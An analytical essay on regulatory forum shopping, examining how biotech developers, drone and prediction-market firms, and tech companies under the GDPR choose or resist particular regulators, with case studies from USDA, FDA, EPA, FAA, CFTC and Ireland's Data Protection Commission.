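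There is no evidence of public harm. Scotts said it had no plans to sell that variety, but it soon used the decision as a precedent. In January 2012 it cited the decision when it told USDA about a second engineered lawn grass (Shank 2012, *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality St. Augustinegrass*), and it made a similar request for another bluegrass. Gregoire, the APHIS official in charge, agreed that this bluegrass was outside the rules and added that the EPA and FDA might still have authority over it. Neither agency had a mandatory review that clearly applied to the plant. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that a plant with no potential to be a pest "can escape regulation entirely" (quoted in The Hagstrom Report, *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass*).

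Developers may avoid plant-pest DNA for legitimate technical reasons, since some newer methods don't need *Agrobacterium*. But in 2011 a Bayer researcher told Ledford that the industry still preferred the bacterium because particle guns often insert several broken copies of a gene. USDA's trigger therefore gave companies a reason to use particle guns, the less predictable method.

Letters like Scotts' became routine. USDA handled 168 of these "Am I Regulated?" inquiries in fiscal years 2011 to 2020 and answered 69 in fiscal 2025 alone, according to APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting*. The average wait fell from 326 days in 2017 to 28 in 2025. The presentation describes the process as "not a risk assessment", so the shorter wait reflects faster decisions about jurisdiction and doesn't measure how quickly USDA can judge safety.

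### USDA's 2020 rule and its vacatur

In May 2020 USDA replaced the plant-pest trigger with the SECURE rule, which based regulation on a plant's properties instead of the method used to make it. A plant was exempt if conventional breeding could have produced it and it seemed unlikely to pose a greater pest risk. Developers could decide for themselves that their plant qualified, with the option of asking USDA to confirm it. Other engineered plants went through a new screening review. USDA said this review took about 41 days on average in some cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

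The consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now escape oversight. Grain merchants also complained, because foreign buyers might reject shipments if nobody could tell them which crops were engineered.

Developers replied that the old system was slow and had little to do with risk. For any plant covered by the rules, the developer had to prove in a formal petition that the plant was no more of a pest than its conventional relative. APHIS's figures suggest that this process mainly suited large companies, which filed 75% of the petitions between 1992 and 2020. Under the SECURE rule, small and medium-sized firms accounted for 80% of the reviews. In the Federal Register (2026), USDA said that decades of evaluations had found no distinct set of risks in engineered plants. This finding supports the developers on plant pests,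 but does not cover other costs, such as an organic farmer's losses when engineered pollen reaches the crop.

On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California vacated the SECURE rule in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* because USDA had broken the law that governs how agencies make rules. The decision revived the pre-2020 rules, including the plant-pest trigger. This was a mixed result for people who wanted more oversight. Gene-edited plants lost their exemption, but many contain no plant-pest DNA and could still avoid regulation through an "Am I Regulated?" letter. A new grass like Scotts', with DNA from three other plant species, needs no screening under the revived rules, though it probably would have under the SECURE rule.

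USDA has since sped up the old petition route, cutting the official timetable from 15 months to six, partly by dropping a separate environmental analysis. It received 11 petitions and extension requests in fiscal 2025 and completed one, for an orchid, within the new limit. Since July 2025, APHIS has also stopped reviewing a petition once it finds that the plant poses no greater pest risk than its comparator, reasoning that it then has no jurisdiction.

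### Pork producers against the FDA

Approval has been harder to get for engineered animals than for engineered plants. The legal definition of a drug includes articles, other than food, that are intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The FDA reads this to cover any deliberate change to an animal's genome, so a pig engineered to resist a virus goes through a process that Congress designed for veterinary medicines. The FDA approved AquaBounty's salmon, which was engineered to grow faster, in 2015, about twenty years after the company first approached the agency, although the company spent part of that time producing data.

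The National Pork Producers Council (2020) called itself "the leading advocate" for moving oversight of gene-edited livestock to USDA. In later comments, the council (2024) argued that plant biotechnology had flourished under USDA while the FDA had approved very few animals, and that companies were seeking approval abroad. The council had a point that drug law is a poor fit for these animals. Even when the FDA waives full approval for a low-risk animal, the developer must label shipments of the live animals as containing an "unapproved drug", according to *Modernizing Animal Biotechnology Regulation* (2026). That paper is by the staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a congressional advisory commission that wants faster routes to market.

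In December 2020 USDA proposed to take over regulation of most genetically modified livestock from the FDA. The following month it signed a memorandum with the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. Morgan Lewis' *USDA's Proposal to Take Back Regulatory Oversight of GM Animals from FDA* (2021) reported that USDA would regulate animals meant for food, fibre or labour, while the FDA would keep those meant for medical uses such as organ transplants. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, refused to back the agreement, saying that his agency "does not support the Memorandum of Understanding". Covington's *FDA Updates Its Approach to Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2024), which quotes him, reports that the two departments released the memorandum on January 19, 2021, the day before President Trump left office.

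The Biden administration never carried out the plan to move oversight of the animals to USDA. Thirteen advocacy groups had urged it to leave oversight with the FDA, Common Dreams (2021) reported. In May 2024 the two agencies signed a new agreement that left the FDA in charge, in consultation with USDA. Peter Lurie, president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, welcomed the outcome. He said that when the dispute began, USDA had too few scientists of its own and had authority over only some species, according to Western Ag Network's *FDA Clarifies Approach to Genomic Alterations in Animals*.

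The producers' preference is as well documented as any in this field, but the switch failed, so there is no resulting change in treatment or harm to the public to measure. An earlier case suggests what a lighter review could miss. In 2019, FDA scientists examined the genome of a bull that Recombinetics had edited to have no horns and found bacterial DNA, including antibiotic resistance genes, that the company had overlooked. The finding weakens the claim that developers can safely certify their own edits, though it does not prove that the animal was dangerous or that USDA would have missed the error.

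The FDA still regulated gene-edited animals in January 2026. It had approved a virus-resistant pig from the breeding company PIC in April 2025, so a large firm can get through the drug approval process. NSCEB proposed that Congress make APHIS responsible for animal health and the FDA responsible for food safety, as with plants, and exempt traits that conventional breeding could have produced. The plan would add staff and expertise at both agencies, which makes it easier to defend than simply moving oversight to the more lenient agency. However, the exemption would leave some animals with no review.

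### Oxitec's mosquitoes

Insects can fall under even more laws than livestock. NSCEB lists two sets of FDA powers, two USDA statutes and the EPA's pesticide law. Oxitec, a company founded in Britain, breeds male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their offspring. A later version kills only the female offspring, because only females bite. Oxitec releases the males to mate with wild females and shrink the local population.

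The FDA first treated the gene inserted into Oxitec's mosquitoes as an animal drug. In August 2016, about five years after Oxitec opened a file with the agency, the FDA concluded that a trial in the Florida Keys would have no significant environmental impact. That November, voters across the county supported a trial, but voters in Key Haven, the proposed site, did not, and the trial there never took place.

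In October 2017 the FDA issued guidance that split oversight of such mosquitoes with the EPA. The EPA would regulate them as pesticides if they were intended to reduce the mosquito population. The FDA would continue to regulate them as drugs if they were intended to prevent disease or to carry less of a virus. Since fewer mosquitoes usually means less disease, a company can influence which agency regulates its product through the claims it makes.

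Oxitec then applied to the EPA and in 2019 sought permission to test its newer mosquito. The agency announced the application that September and granted an experimental permit the following spring. It required weekly sampling and could cancel the permit if something went wrong. Releases in the Keys began in 2021. Opponents complained that the EPA had no rules written for engineered insects and had not convened an outside scientific panel.

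The switch is certain here, but the rest of the evidence is weak. Oxitec supported the move, but the FDA had its own reasons to hand over a product that works like a pesticide. The EPA was faster, but it reviewed a different mosquito and could build on years of earlier work. Nobody has shown that the Florida releases harmed people or wildlife. Developers told NSCEB that the EPA has the strongest expertise in biotech insects, and that registration as a pesticide helps them satisfy state regulators and foreign buyers. Escaping review would give them little of this benefit, so the EPA being better suited to the product is a reasonable explanation for the switch.

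### Cell-cultured meat

The cattle industry, a powerful competitor of companies that grow meat from animal cells, had its own views on who should regulate the new product. In February 2018 the United States Cattlemen's Association asked USDA to reserve the words "beef" and "meat" for products from slaughtered animals. The larger National Cattlemen's Beef Association wanted USDA to be the main regulator. USDA inspects meat plants daily and approves labels before sale, and cattle producers said their new rivals should face the same rules. They also knew the department well, because it promotes farm products as well as inspecting them. Many supporters of cultured meat leaned toward the FDA, which understood cell culture and would not require daily inspection.

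Both agencies had a plausible legal claim to oversee cultured meat, because the laws that put meat and poultry under USDA instead of the FDA were written for slaughterhouses. In August 2018 Memphis Meats, a leading start-up, and the main trade association of meat packers jointly asked the White House for shared oversight. The agencies agreed to this in March 2019. The FDA supervises the collection and growth of the cells. USDA takes over at harvest, inspects the processing and approves the label. The FDA oversees cultured fish, other than catfish, throughout.

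Neither side got its stated first choice. Because no agency had regulated the product before, the company was not leaving an earlier regulator, and there was no earlier treatment to compare. Upside Foods (formerly Memphis Meats) completed its FDA consultation in November 2022 and received USDA's permission to sell its chicken in June 2023, more than four years after the agreement. It is unclear how much of that time was due to having two agencies, because the company was also developing its product and building a plant.

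Shared oversight made it harder for either industry to gain an advantage in Washington, but the dispute continued in the states. Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultured meat in 2024, and several other states followed. Cattle ranchers supported the Florida ban, which did far more to protect them from competition than USDA inspection could have. The ban fits George Stigler's theory of regulation, in which industries seek to acquire power over competing products.

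### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and runs, such as a genetic test for inherited cancer risk. A 1976 law gave the FDA authority over medical devices, including the test kits that manufacturers sell to hospitals. The agency maintained that the law also covered laboratories' own tests, but for decades it chose not to enforce most requirements for them. The laboratories' main regulator was the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which checks their staff, procedures and accuracy. CMS does not review tests before they go on sale to determine whether doctors can learn anything useful about a patient's health from the results.

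In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end this exemption over four years, which it expected to affect nearly 80,000 existing tests. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued, arguing that a test is a service that trained professionals perform, not a device that someone sells. On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas agreed and vacated the rule. After *Loper Bright*, he did not have to defer to the FDA's reading of the statute. The government did not appeal, and the FDA withdrew the rule in September 2025.

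The laboratories had a serious argument about risk as well as law. They update tests often, and a test for a rare disease may never earn back the cost of FDA review. But CMS oversight has limits. Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud, offered most of its tests as laboratory-developed ones. CMS did not revoke its California laboratory's certificate until 2016, after patients had received unreliable results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, FDA officials found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 requests they reviewed from laboratories seeking emergency authorisation for tests. Those laboratories were working in a hurry, so the figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary times.

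The laboratories clearly preferred their existing supervisor, but they did not switch to it from another. They stopped the FDA from becoming a second supervisor, so they are more accurately accused of successfully resisting oversight than of forum shopping. Nobody has measured how many patients FDA review would have protected or how many useful tests it would have eliminated. Forum shopping in the strict sense remains possible for companies that can choose their business model, because a company that sells test kits needs FDA review, while one that tests patients' samples in its own laboratory usually does not.

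### Escaping review or changing reviewer

The EPA reviewed the mosquitoes after they left the FDA, and the sampling it requires can show whether its decision was sound. The USDA did not review Scotts' first bluegrass. When a product escapes review, the fourth part of the test is especially hard to meet because no agency is collecting the evidence. A lack of documented harm is therefore weaker reassurance for these products than for products that regulators monitor.

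USDA's latest plans could blur this line. In May 2026 it asked the public whether it should stop treating engineered organisms separately from conventional ones, and received 1,153 comments. *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that USDA has also been preparing a rule to exempt plants and microbes already subject to EPA regulation, but had not published a proposal by August 3. USDA's reason is that two agencies are reviewing the same product. The wording matters because the EPA has exempted some low-risk pesticide-producing plants from registration. At its February meeting, APHIS described relief for products that the EPA has registered or permitted, which would ensure that one agency had reviewed them. An exemption for anything "subject to" EPA regulation could also cover plants that the EPA has decided not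 to review.

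## How drone and prediction-market firms use federal law against states

A biotechnology company that switches federal regulators usually doesn't change state law by doing so. A firm can gain more from a federal regulator whose authority preempts state and local rules. Preemption can happen in three ways. Congress can write it into a statute. Courts can find that federal law covers a field so fully that it leaves states no room to regulate. Courts can also find that a particular state rule conflicts with federal law, either because a firm cannot obey both or because the state rule obstructs what Congress wanted.

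A firm can benefit from having a federal regulator even if that regulator is strict. Suppose a firm sells in 40 states and spends $300,000 a year complying with each state's rules, or $12 million in all. If a federal agency with exclusive authority imposed rules that cost $5 million a year to follow, the firm would spend far more than it does on any one state's rules but still save $7 million a year overall. So a firm that supports federal authority, as some AI developers do in opposing state AI laws, may want uniform rules, lenient rules or both.

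### Who controls the air above a garden

Federal law gives the US government sovereignty over the country's airspace and makes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for its safe use. The FAA says that this responsibility begins at the ground. But in *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about military planes that flew 83 feet above a chicken farm, the Supreme Court held that landowners own at least as much of the space above their land as they can occupy or use. The Court didn't set the height at which that ownership ends, and small drones fly mostly in the airspace where this left ownership unsettled.

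Congress first told the FAA in 2012 to integrate drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The same law barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft flown as a hobby under a national organisation's safety guidelines, an exemption that the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main hobbyists' group, had lobbied for. When the FAA made hobbyists register their drones anyway, hobbyist John Taylor sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the requirement in 2017. Congress restored registration that December and repealed the exemption in 2018. Recreational pilots now have to pass a safety test and, in most places, stay below 400 feet. The Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, had pressed for the repeal because its members wanted every drone in the low airspace to be identifiable. The stricter federal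 rules it sought would apply mainly to people outside the industry.

*Singer v. City of Newton* (2017) is the best-known case on local drone rules. Newton, a Boston suburb, required owners to register drones with the city. It banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission, flights at any height over city land without the city's permission, and flights beyond the operator's sight. Michael Singer, a Newton doctor with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, sued. The FAA generally keeps small drones below 400 feet, so the city's rules left almost nowhere to fly without someone's permission. The judge struck down all four provisions because they conflicted with federal rules, but rejected the broader argument that federal law bars all local drone rules.

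Other courts have let states regulate drones more freely. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas restrictions on drone photography and on low flights over prisons, sports venues and critical infrastructure. States and cities also keep their powers over land use, trespass and privacy, so a city that cannot close its airspace may still refuse to permit a launch site.

Several members of Congress have tried to give states control of the lowest airspace. Senator Dianne Feinstein's Drone Federalism Act of 2017 would have let state and local governments set reasonable limits on the time, manner and place of flights below 200 feet. Senator Mike Lee's bills of 2019 and 2021 also set the line at 200 feet. Drone companies warned of a patchwork of rules, and none of these bills passed. The height mattered to the companies because every delivery drone has to pass through the bottom 200 feet, so whoever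 controls that layer can stop deliveries. The Transportation Department offered local governments a smaller role in a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020, in which they tested drone operations with companies under FAA supervision.

### Amazon tests its drones abroad

The FAA was often a greater obstacle to drone companies than any city. Until 2014 it treated almost all commercial drone flights as illegal without its specific approval. In July 2014 Amazon asked for permission to test delivery drones outdoors near Seattle. Amazon was still waiting in December, when it told the FAA that it would have to move more of its research abroad. It was already testing in Britain.

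The FAA approved one Amazon prototype in March 2015. Five days later Amazon executive Paul Misener told a Senate subcommittee that the company had already abandoned that design, and that no other country had made it wait more than a month or two. At the end of the month *The Guardian* reported that Amazon was testing drones in British Columbia, about 2,000 feet from the American border. In April the FAA gave Amazon a broader exemption that covered its newer models.

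The FAA had been granting exemptions to film companies since September 2014, and in March 2015 it simplified flight approvals for every company with an exemption, so Amazon's pressure may not have caused the change, though the order of events suggests it did. Amazon also got less than it wanted, because it still had to keep test drones below 400 feet and within sight of a pilot, a condition that made real deliveries impractical. It made its first customer delivery in England, in December 2016, and did not get the FAA's certificate to operate as a drone airline until August 2020. Moving its tests may have got Amazon an answer sooner, but it still needed the FAA's approval to deliver parcels in America.

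### The rule for flights beyond the operator's sight

Drone companies have waited longest for a general rule on flights beyond the operator's sight, most of which still need individual approval. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine and could change emergency response, infrastructure inspection and delivery, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026). Congress ordered the FAA to propose a rule by September 2024, but the agency did not publish one until August 7, 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3, 2026, that the White House had been reviewing the final version since July 10 and that the FAA had until December 7 to issue it.

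The main dispute is over which aircraft must yield. Small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to yield to a drone. The proposal includes exceptions near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the public comment period on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

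The proposal would shift some of the burden of avoiding collisions from drone companies to private pilots, so the FAA may become a more attractive regulator than it was in 2014. But drone companies spent years under the FAA's stricter rules before this proposal, and Aviation Week's *Waypoint* quotes industry officials who regard it as only a starting point for operating at commercial scale.

### How a football bet becomes a swap

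A prediction market lets customers trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if something happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Baltimore wins a football game, and it trades at 40 cents. The buyer puts up 40 cents, the seller puts up 60, and whoever is right takes the dollar. A sportsbook customer would call this a bet, and most states require a licence to offer one. Prediction-market companies say the contract is a swap, a type of derivative under the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction.

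Swaps were traditionally agreements to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The Dodd-Frank Act defined them much more broadly, to include a payment that depends on whether an event occurs, provided the event is associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. A football result affects broadcasters, hotels and team sponsors, so the prediction-market companies say that a contract on the result is a swap. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, by the law firm Dechert, similarly explains that many event contracts are commodity options, which the law treats as swaps, and that the definition would generally cover the others too.

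A firm that wants to use this route first gets the CFTC to designate it as a contract market, the legal term for a derivatives exchange. Kalshi obtained its designation in 2020. The exchange then writes a contract and certifies to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law. It can start offering the contract once it has filed that certification, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). Asking the CFTC for approval first is optional. If a state gambling regulator objects, the exchange replies that only the CFTC can regulate the contract.

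Congress allowed the CFTC to prohibit event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or illegal activity. In 2023 the agency used this power against Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued and won in 2024. In that case, Kalshi argued that "gaming" meant contracts on games such as the Super Bowl, which it said were unlikely to serve any commercial purpose. It began offering sports contracts in early 2025.

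### The CFTC sues the states

In 2025, CFTC staff warned exchanges that states could take action against them over sports contracts. The agency withdrew the warning on February 4, 2026, and on February 17 it told the Ninth Circuit appeals court that it had exclusive jurisdiction over prediction markets, according to Dechert. Selig (2026), the agency's chairman, repeated the claim to the House Agriculture Committee in April.

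By June the CFTC had extended its lawsuits from Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois to five more states, which Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* lists as Minnesota, New Mexico, New York, Rhode Island and Wisconsin. The agency sued Utah in late October. The next day, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026), Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies. The prosecutors dropped the charges after Kalshi stopped offering sports contracts in the state, so Utah got much of what it wanted despite the federal lawsuit. The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026) reports that the CFTC has also sued Louisiana and is pressing exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions.

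### Courts divide over sports contracts

Four federal appeals courts have ruled on whether states can act against sports contracts, and three have sided with the states.

| Appeals court | State | Winner | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April 2026 | New Jersey | Kalshi | The federal government has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Nevada | The state | States may regulate sports contracts on prediction markets |
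| Sixth Circuit, September 2026 | Ohio and Tennessee | The states | Kalshi had not shown that the contracts are swaps, and federal law would not displace state gambling law even if they were |
| Fourth Circuit, November 2026 | Maryland | The state | Two of three judges ruled for Maryland, for different reasons |

The Sixth and Fourth Circuit rulings concern preliminary injunctions, temporary orders that would protect Kalshi while its lawsuits continue, so they do not settle those cases. Trial courts have also split. In the last week of July 2026, one federal judge blocked a Minnesota law against certain event contracts, and another refused to stop Wisconsin from enforcing its gambling law, according to *CFTC Proposes Conflicts Rules for Affiliated Registrants* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026).

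One objection to Kalshi's reading of the law is that if any event with economic consequences can support a swap, an ordinary sportsbook bet is a swap too. Dodd-Frank requires members of the public to trade swaps on CFTC-regulated exchanges, so Congress would have outlawed every state-licensed sportsbook in 2010, though no one noticed at the time. In October 2026 the CFTC tried to fix this problem with two rules (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). One, which took effect on publication, excluded bets at licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap. The other, still a proposal, would write event contracts into the definition. Kalshi promptly cited the new rules when it asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case it had lost.

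According to Yang's *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*, the CFTC finalised rules on December 4 that explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction, but the new definition of a swap was still a proposal. Even after *Loper Bright*, judges must respect a power that Congress has explicitly delegated, and Dodd-Frank expressly lets regulators "further define" a swap. The rules may therefore carry more weight than the CFTC's legal briefs, though states can still argue that the agency has defined the word too broadly.

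The Supreme Court may have to settle the dispute. By October, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had urged it to hear New Jersey's appeal (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). On December 7, Kalshi asked the justices to wait. It wants them to leave its New Jersey victory in place and send the Sixth and Ninth Circuit cases back for reconsideration under the CFTC's new rules (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Doesn't Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*). If the Court agrees, rules written by the CFTC, Kalshi's preferred regulator, could help reverse Kalshi's losses in those two circuits.

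### When one national rule is worth having

The case for uniform rules is strong for aircraft. A delivery drone can cross several city boundaries in a few minutes, and its operator cannot safely change height or route at each one. If neighbouring cities set different altitudes, drones could fly into each other's path or toward crewed aircraft. A city that sets its own rules can also harm people outside it by breaking a route that serves the whole region.

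But people on the ground bear the noise and loss of privacy, and uniform flight rules can leave them little influence over either. In 2024 Amazon wanted to more than double its daily flights from a site in College Station, Texas, where residents had complained about the noise. The mayor, John Nichols, wrote to the FAA to object, but the decision was the FAA's. Local police are also much more likely than federal inspectors to be nearby when someone flies a drone dangerously. A sensible division would give the FAA control over altitude, routes and equipment, and leave launch sites, trespass and voyeurism to local governments. American law is already fairly close to this, though the boundary between federal and local authority is uncertain near the ground.

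Prediction markets have a weaker case. They can reasonably say that their customers trade with one another instead of betting against a bookmaker, and that a single national market brings more buyers and sellers together and produces better prices. Fifty sets of contract terms would split that market. But online sportsbooks have obeyed different state laws for years by checking where each customer is, and Nevada has made one prediction market do the same. In July 2026 the platform agreed to block customers in the state or pay $120,000 a day, after state investigators said they had got past its existing controls.

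States would also lose consumer protections and tax revenue if the CFTC's view prevailed. They license and tax sportsbooks, usually set a minimum age of 21, fund treatment for gambling addiction and let addicted customers ban themselves. New York takes 51% of online sportsbooks' revenue. Kalshi accepts customers at 18 and operates in states whose voters or legislators have never allowed sports betting. The CFTC does police the market for manipulation. In July 2026 it fined a former member of Congress and banned him from trading for three years over a contract on attendance at the State of the Union address, an outcome he controlled. But Congress designed the CFTC to protect the integrity of derivatives trading, and the agency lacks the staff and experience to replace dozens of state gambling regulators.

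### Uniformity or leniency?

The evidence of shopping for leniency is weaker for drone companies than for prediction markets. The FAA banned most commercial drone flights when many cities had no drone rules, and it can still require approval before a flight and fine operators afterwards. Companies that mainly wanted light supervision would have had little reason to defend the FAA's authority. Wanting uniform rules explains their choice better, although they also benefited from the agency's relative lack of interest in privacy.

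Prediction markets moved toward a regulator that requires less before a product goes on sale. A sportsbook needs a state's permission to open, while a designated exchange can certify its own contracts. In December 2025 DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest sportsbooks, launched prediction apps and offered sports contracts mainly in states where they could not legally run a sportsbook. This let them sell a similar product in those states under a different regulator.

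Kalshi chose the CFTC years before it offered sports contracts, and the agency fought it in court over election contracts. Kalshi may have begun by looking for a regulator that suited a new kind of exchange, then found that the same designation could help it avoid state gambling laws. The CFTC's later support does not prove that the industry controls the agency, because officials may sincerely believe their reading of the statute or simply want a larger jurisdiction. Kalshi's preference for the CFTC, the agency's change of position and the lighter regulation are all well documented. Nobody has yet measured how much additional gambling harm resulted, and that will be difficult while customers can move freely between sportsbooks and prediction markets.

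## How firms choose a supervising country in the European Union

Drone and prediction-market companies tried to replace many state regulators with one federal agency. European Union privacy law also offers companies a single regulator, but it is a national one, and a company's internal organisation determines which country's regulator it gets.

### The one-stop-shop

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 25, 2018. Each member state has an independent data protection authority, which can fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. When a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the authority where the company has its "main establishment" leads the case. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If a different EU office decides how and why the company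 uses data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office is the main establishment.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its first deadline, and its ruling binds the lead authority. In an emergency, any authority can impose measures in its own country for up to three months.

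A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so the data protection authorities of all member states can act against it. Clearview AI is an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Having a single lead authority is therefore valuable even if that authority is strict.

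Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI all have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads many of the largest cases. Amazon's lead authority is the Luxembourg regulator, which fined the company €746 million in 2021.

### Slow cases and overruled decisions

Critics mainly fault Ireland for delay. On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, accusing each of forcing users to consent. France handled the Google complaint and fined the company €50 million in less than eight months. The other three went to Ireland, which took about 55 months to decide the Facebook case. Part of the difference is that France acted alone, while the one-stop-shop required Ireland to consult other authorities. But Ireland took about 40 of the 55 months to produce a draft decision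 to share with them.

A later inquiry, into Google's use of location data, took even longer. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened it in February 2020 and announced a €403 million fine on September 21, 2026, more than six and a half years later. It found that Google had broken rules on lawfulness, transparency and how long it kept the data, and gave the company six months to comply. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) reports that the decision covers conduct that ended in February 2020 and relates to complaints dating back to 2018.

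Other authorities have also found Ireland too lenient. By the end of 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) had settled nine disputes over lead authorities' draft decisions, and eight of the drafts were Irish. In several cases the board's ruling led to a much larger fine.

| Case | Ireland's proposed fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
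| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, personalised advertising (2022) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

Ireland proposed at most €109 million across these five cases, but the final fines totaled about €1.8 billion. Ireland also challenged an instruction from the Board to investigate Meta further, and the EU's General Court ruled against Ireland in January 2025.

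Ireland is less unusual than its share of eight of the nine disputes suggests, because it leads so many of the big cases. The ninth dispute concerned France, which proposed fining the hotel group Accor €100,000 and eventually fined it €600,000. Ireland has also imposed large fines without the Board having to intervene, including €310 million on LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million on TikTok in 2025.

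Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed more than half of all GDPR fines by value but has collected very little of the money. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the DPC's fines at about €4.5 billion, of which the regulator had collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent. A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies usually appeal. The delay weakens the deterrent because, at a discount rate of 8% a year, a fine paid eight years after the conduct costs a company little more than half its face value.

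The DPC's workload is growing too. It received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, up 45%, and concluded 11,734, up 12%, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. As lead authority, it concluded 208 cross-border complaints, up 43%. It also completed four large inquiries with fines totaling about €531 million, nearly all from the TikTok case.

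### The 2025 procedural reform

Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, a law firm's briefing, attributes delays partly to inconsistent national procedures. Before they reached the substance of a complaint, authorities could disagree about whether it was admissible or what rights the parties had. In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets common rules on both. A lead authority will generally have 15 months to submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Other authorities will see more of the lead authority's work through a shared electronic file, which the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes as an extra source of information for their objections.

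The new rules apply from April 2, 2027, and only to cases that begin after that date (Arthur Cox, 2025). They would have required a draft in the Google location case within 27 months. They do not change how a company gets its lead authority, and they cannot make Irish courts confirm fines faster.

### Tax, language or the regulator?

The timing suggests that most of the older companies did not move to Ireland for its privacy regulator. Google set up its European headquarters in Dublin in the early 2000s, and Facebook chose the city in 2008. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not propose the GDPR until 2012. Ireland offered a 12.5% corporate tax rate, an English-speaking workforce and access to the EU market. The regulator may also have been a minor attraction, since the earlier privacy law gave some weight to where a company was established, but its influence would be hard to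 separate from that of the other attractions.

Later changes are more revealing because companies made them after the one-stop-shop began. In the French case, Google argued that Ireland should lead because its European headquarters was there. France refused because the Irish company did not yet make the relevant decisions about users' data. Google put its Irish company in charge of European users' data on January 22, 2019, the day after France announced the fine, though it had told users about the change in December.

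TikTok and OpenAI made Irish companies responsible for European users' data after authorities in other EU countries had begun investigating them. TikTok did so in July 2020, while the Dutch authority was examining its treatment of children. The Dutch authority fined TikTok €750,000 for an earlier breach and passed the rest of the case to Ireland. OpenAI made the change in February 2024, less than a year after Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT.

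Google meets two parts of the test for forum shopping because it stated a preference and switched supervising countries. Its treatment also changed, though not entirely in its favor. In a different case, Ireland took about ten times as long as France had and imposed a fine eight times as large. TikTok has received €875 million in Irish fines since its move. These companies may have wanted to deal with one authority instead of about thirty, which they could have done from any member state. Ireland was the obvious choice for companies that already had offices there.

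No study of privacy regulators has used the design of the bank research, in which state and federal examiners alternated at the same bank. Differences between countries in average fines or case lengths mostly reflect differences between the companies they supervise. A better study would give the same files to several authorities, or track similar complaints about one company before and after it moved to another supervising country. No one has established how much privacy Europeans lost through Irish delays, partly because companies such as Google changed some practices while the cases were still open.

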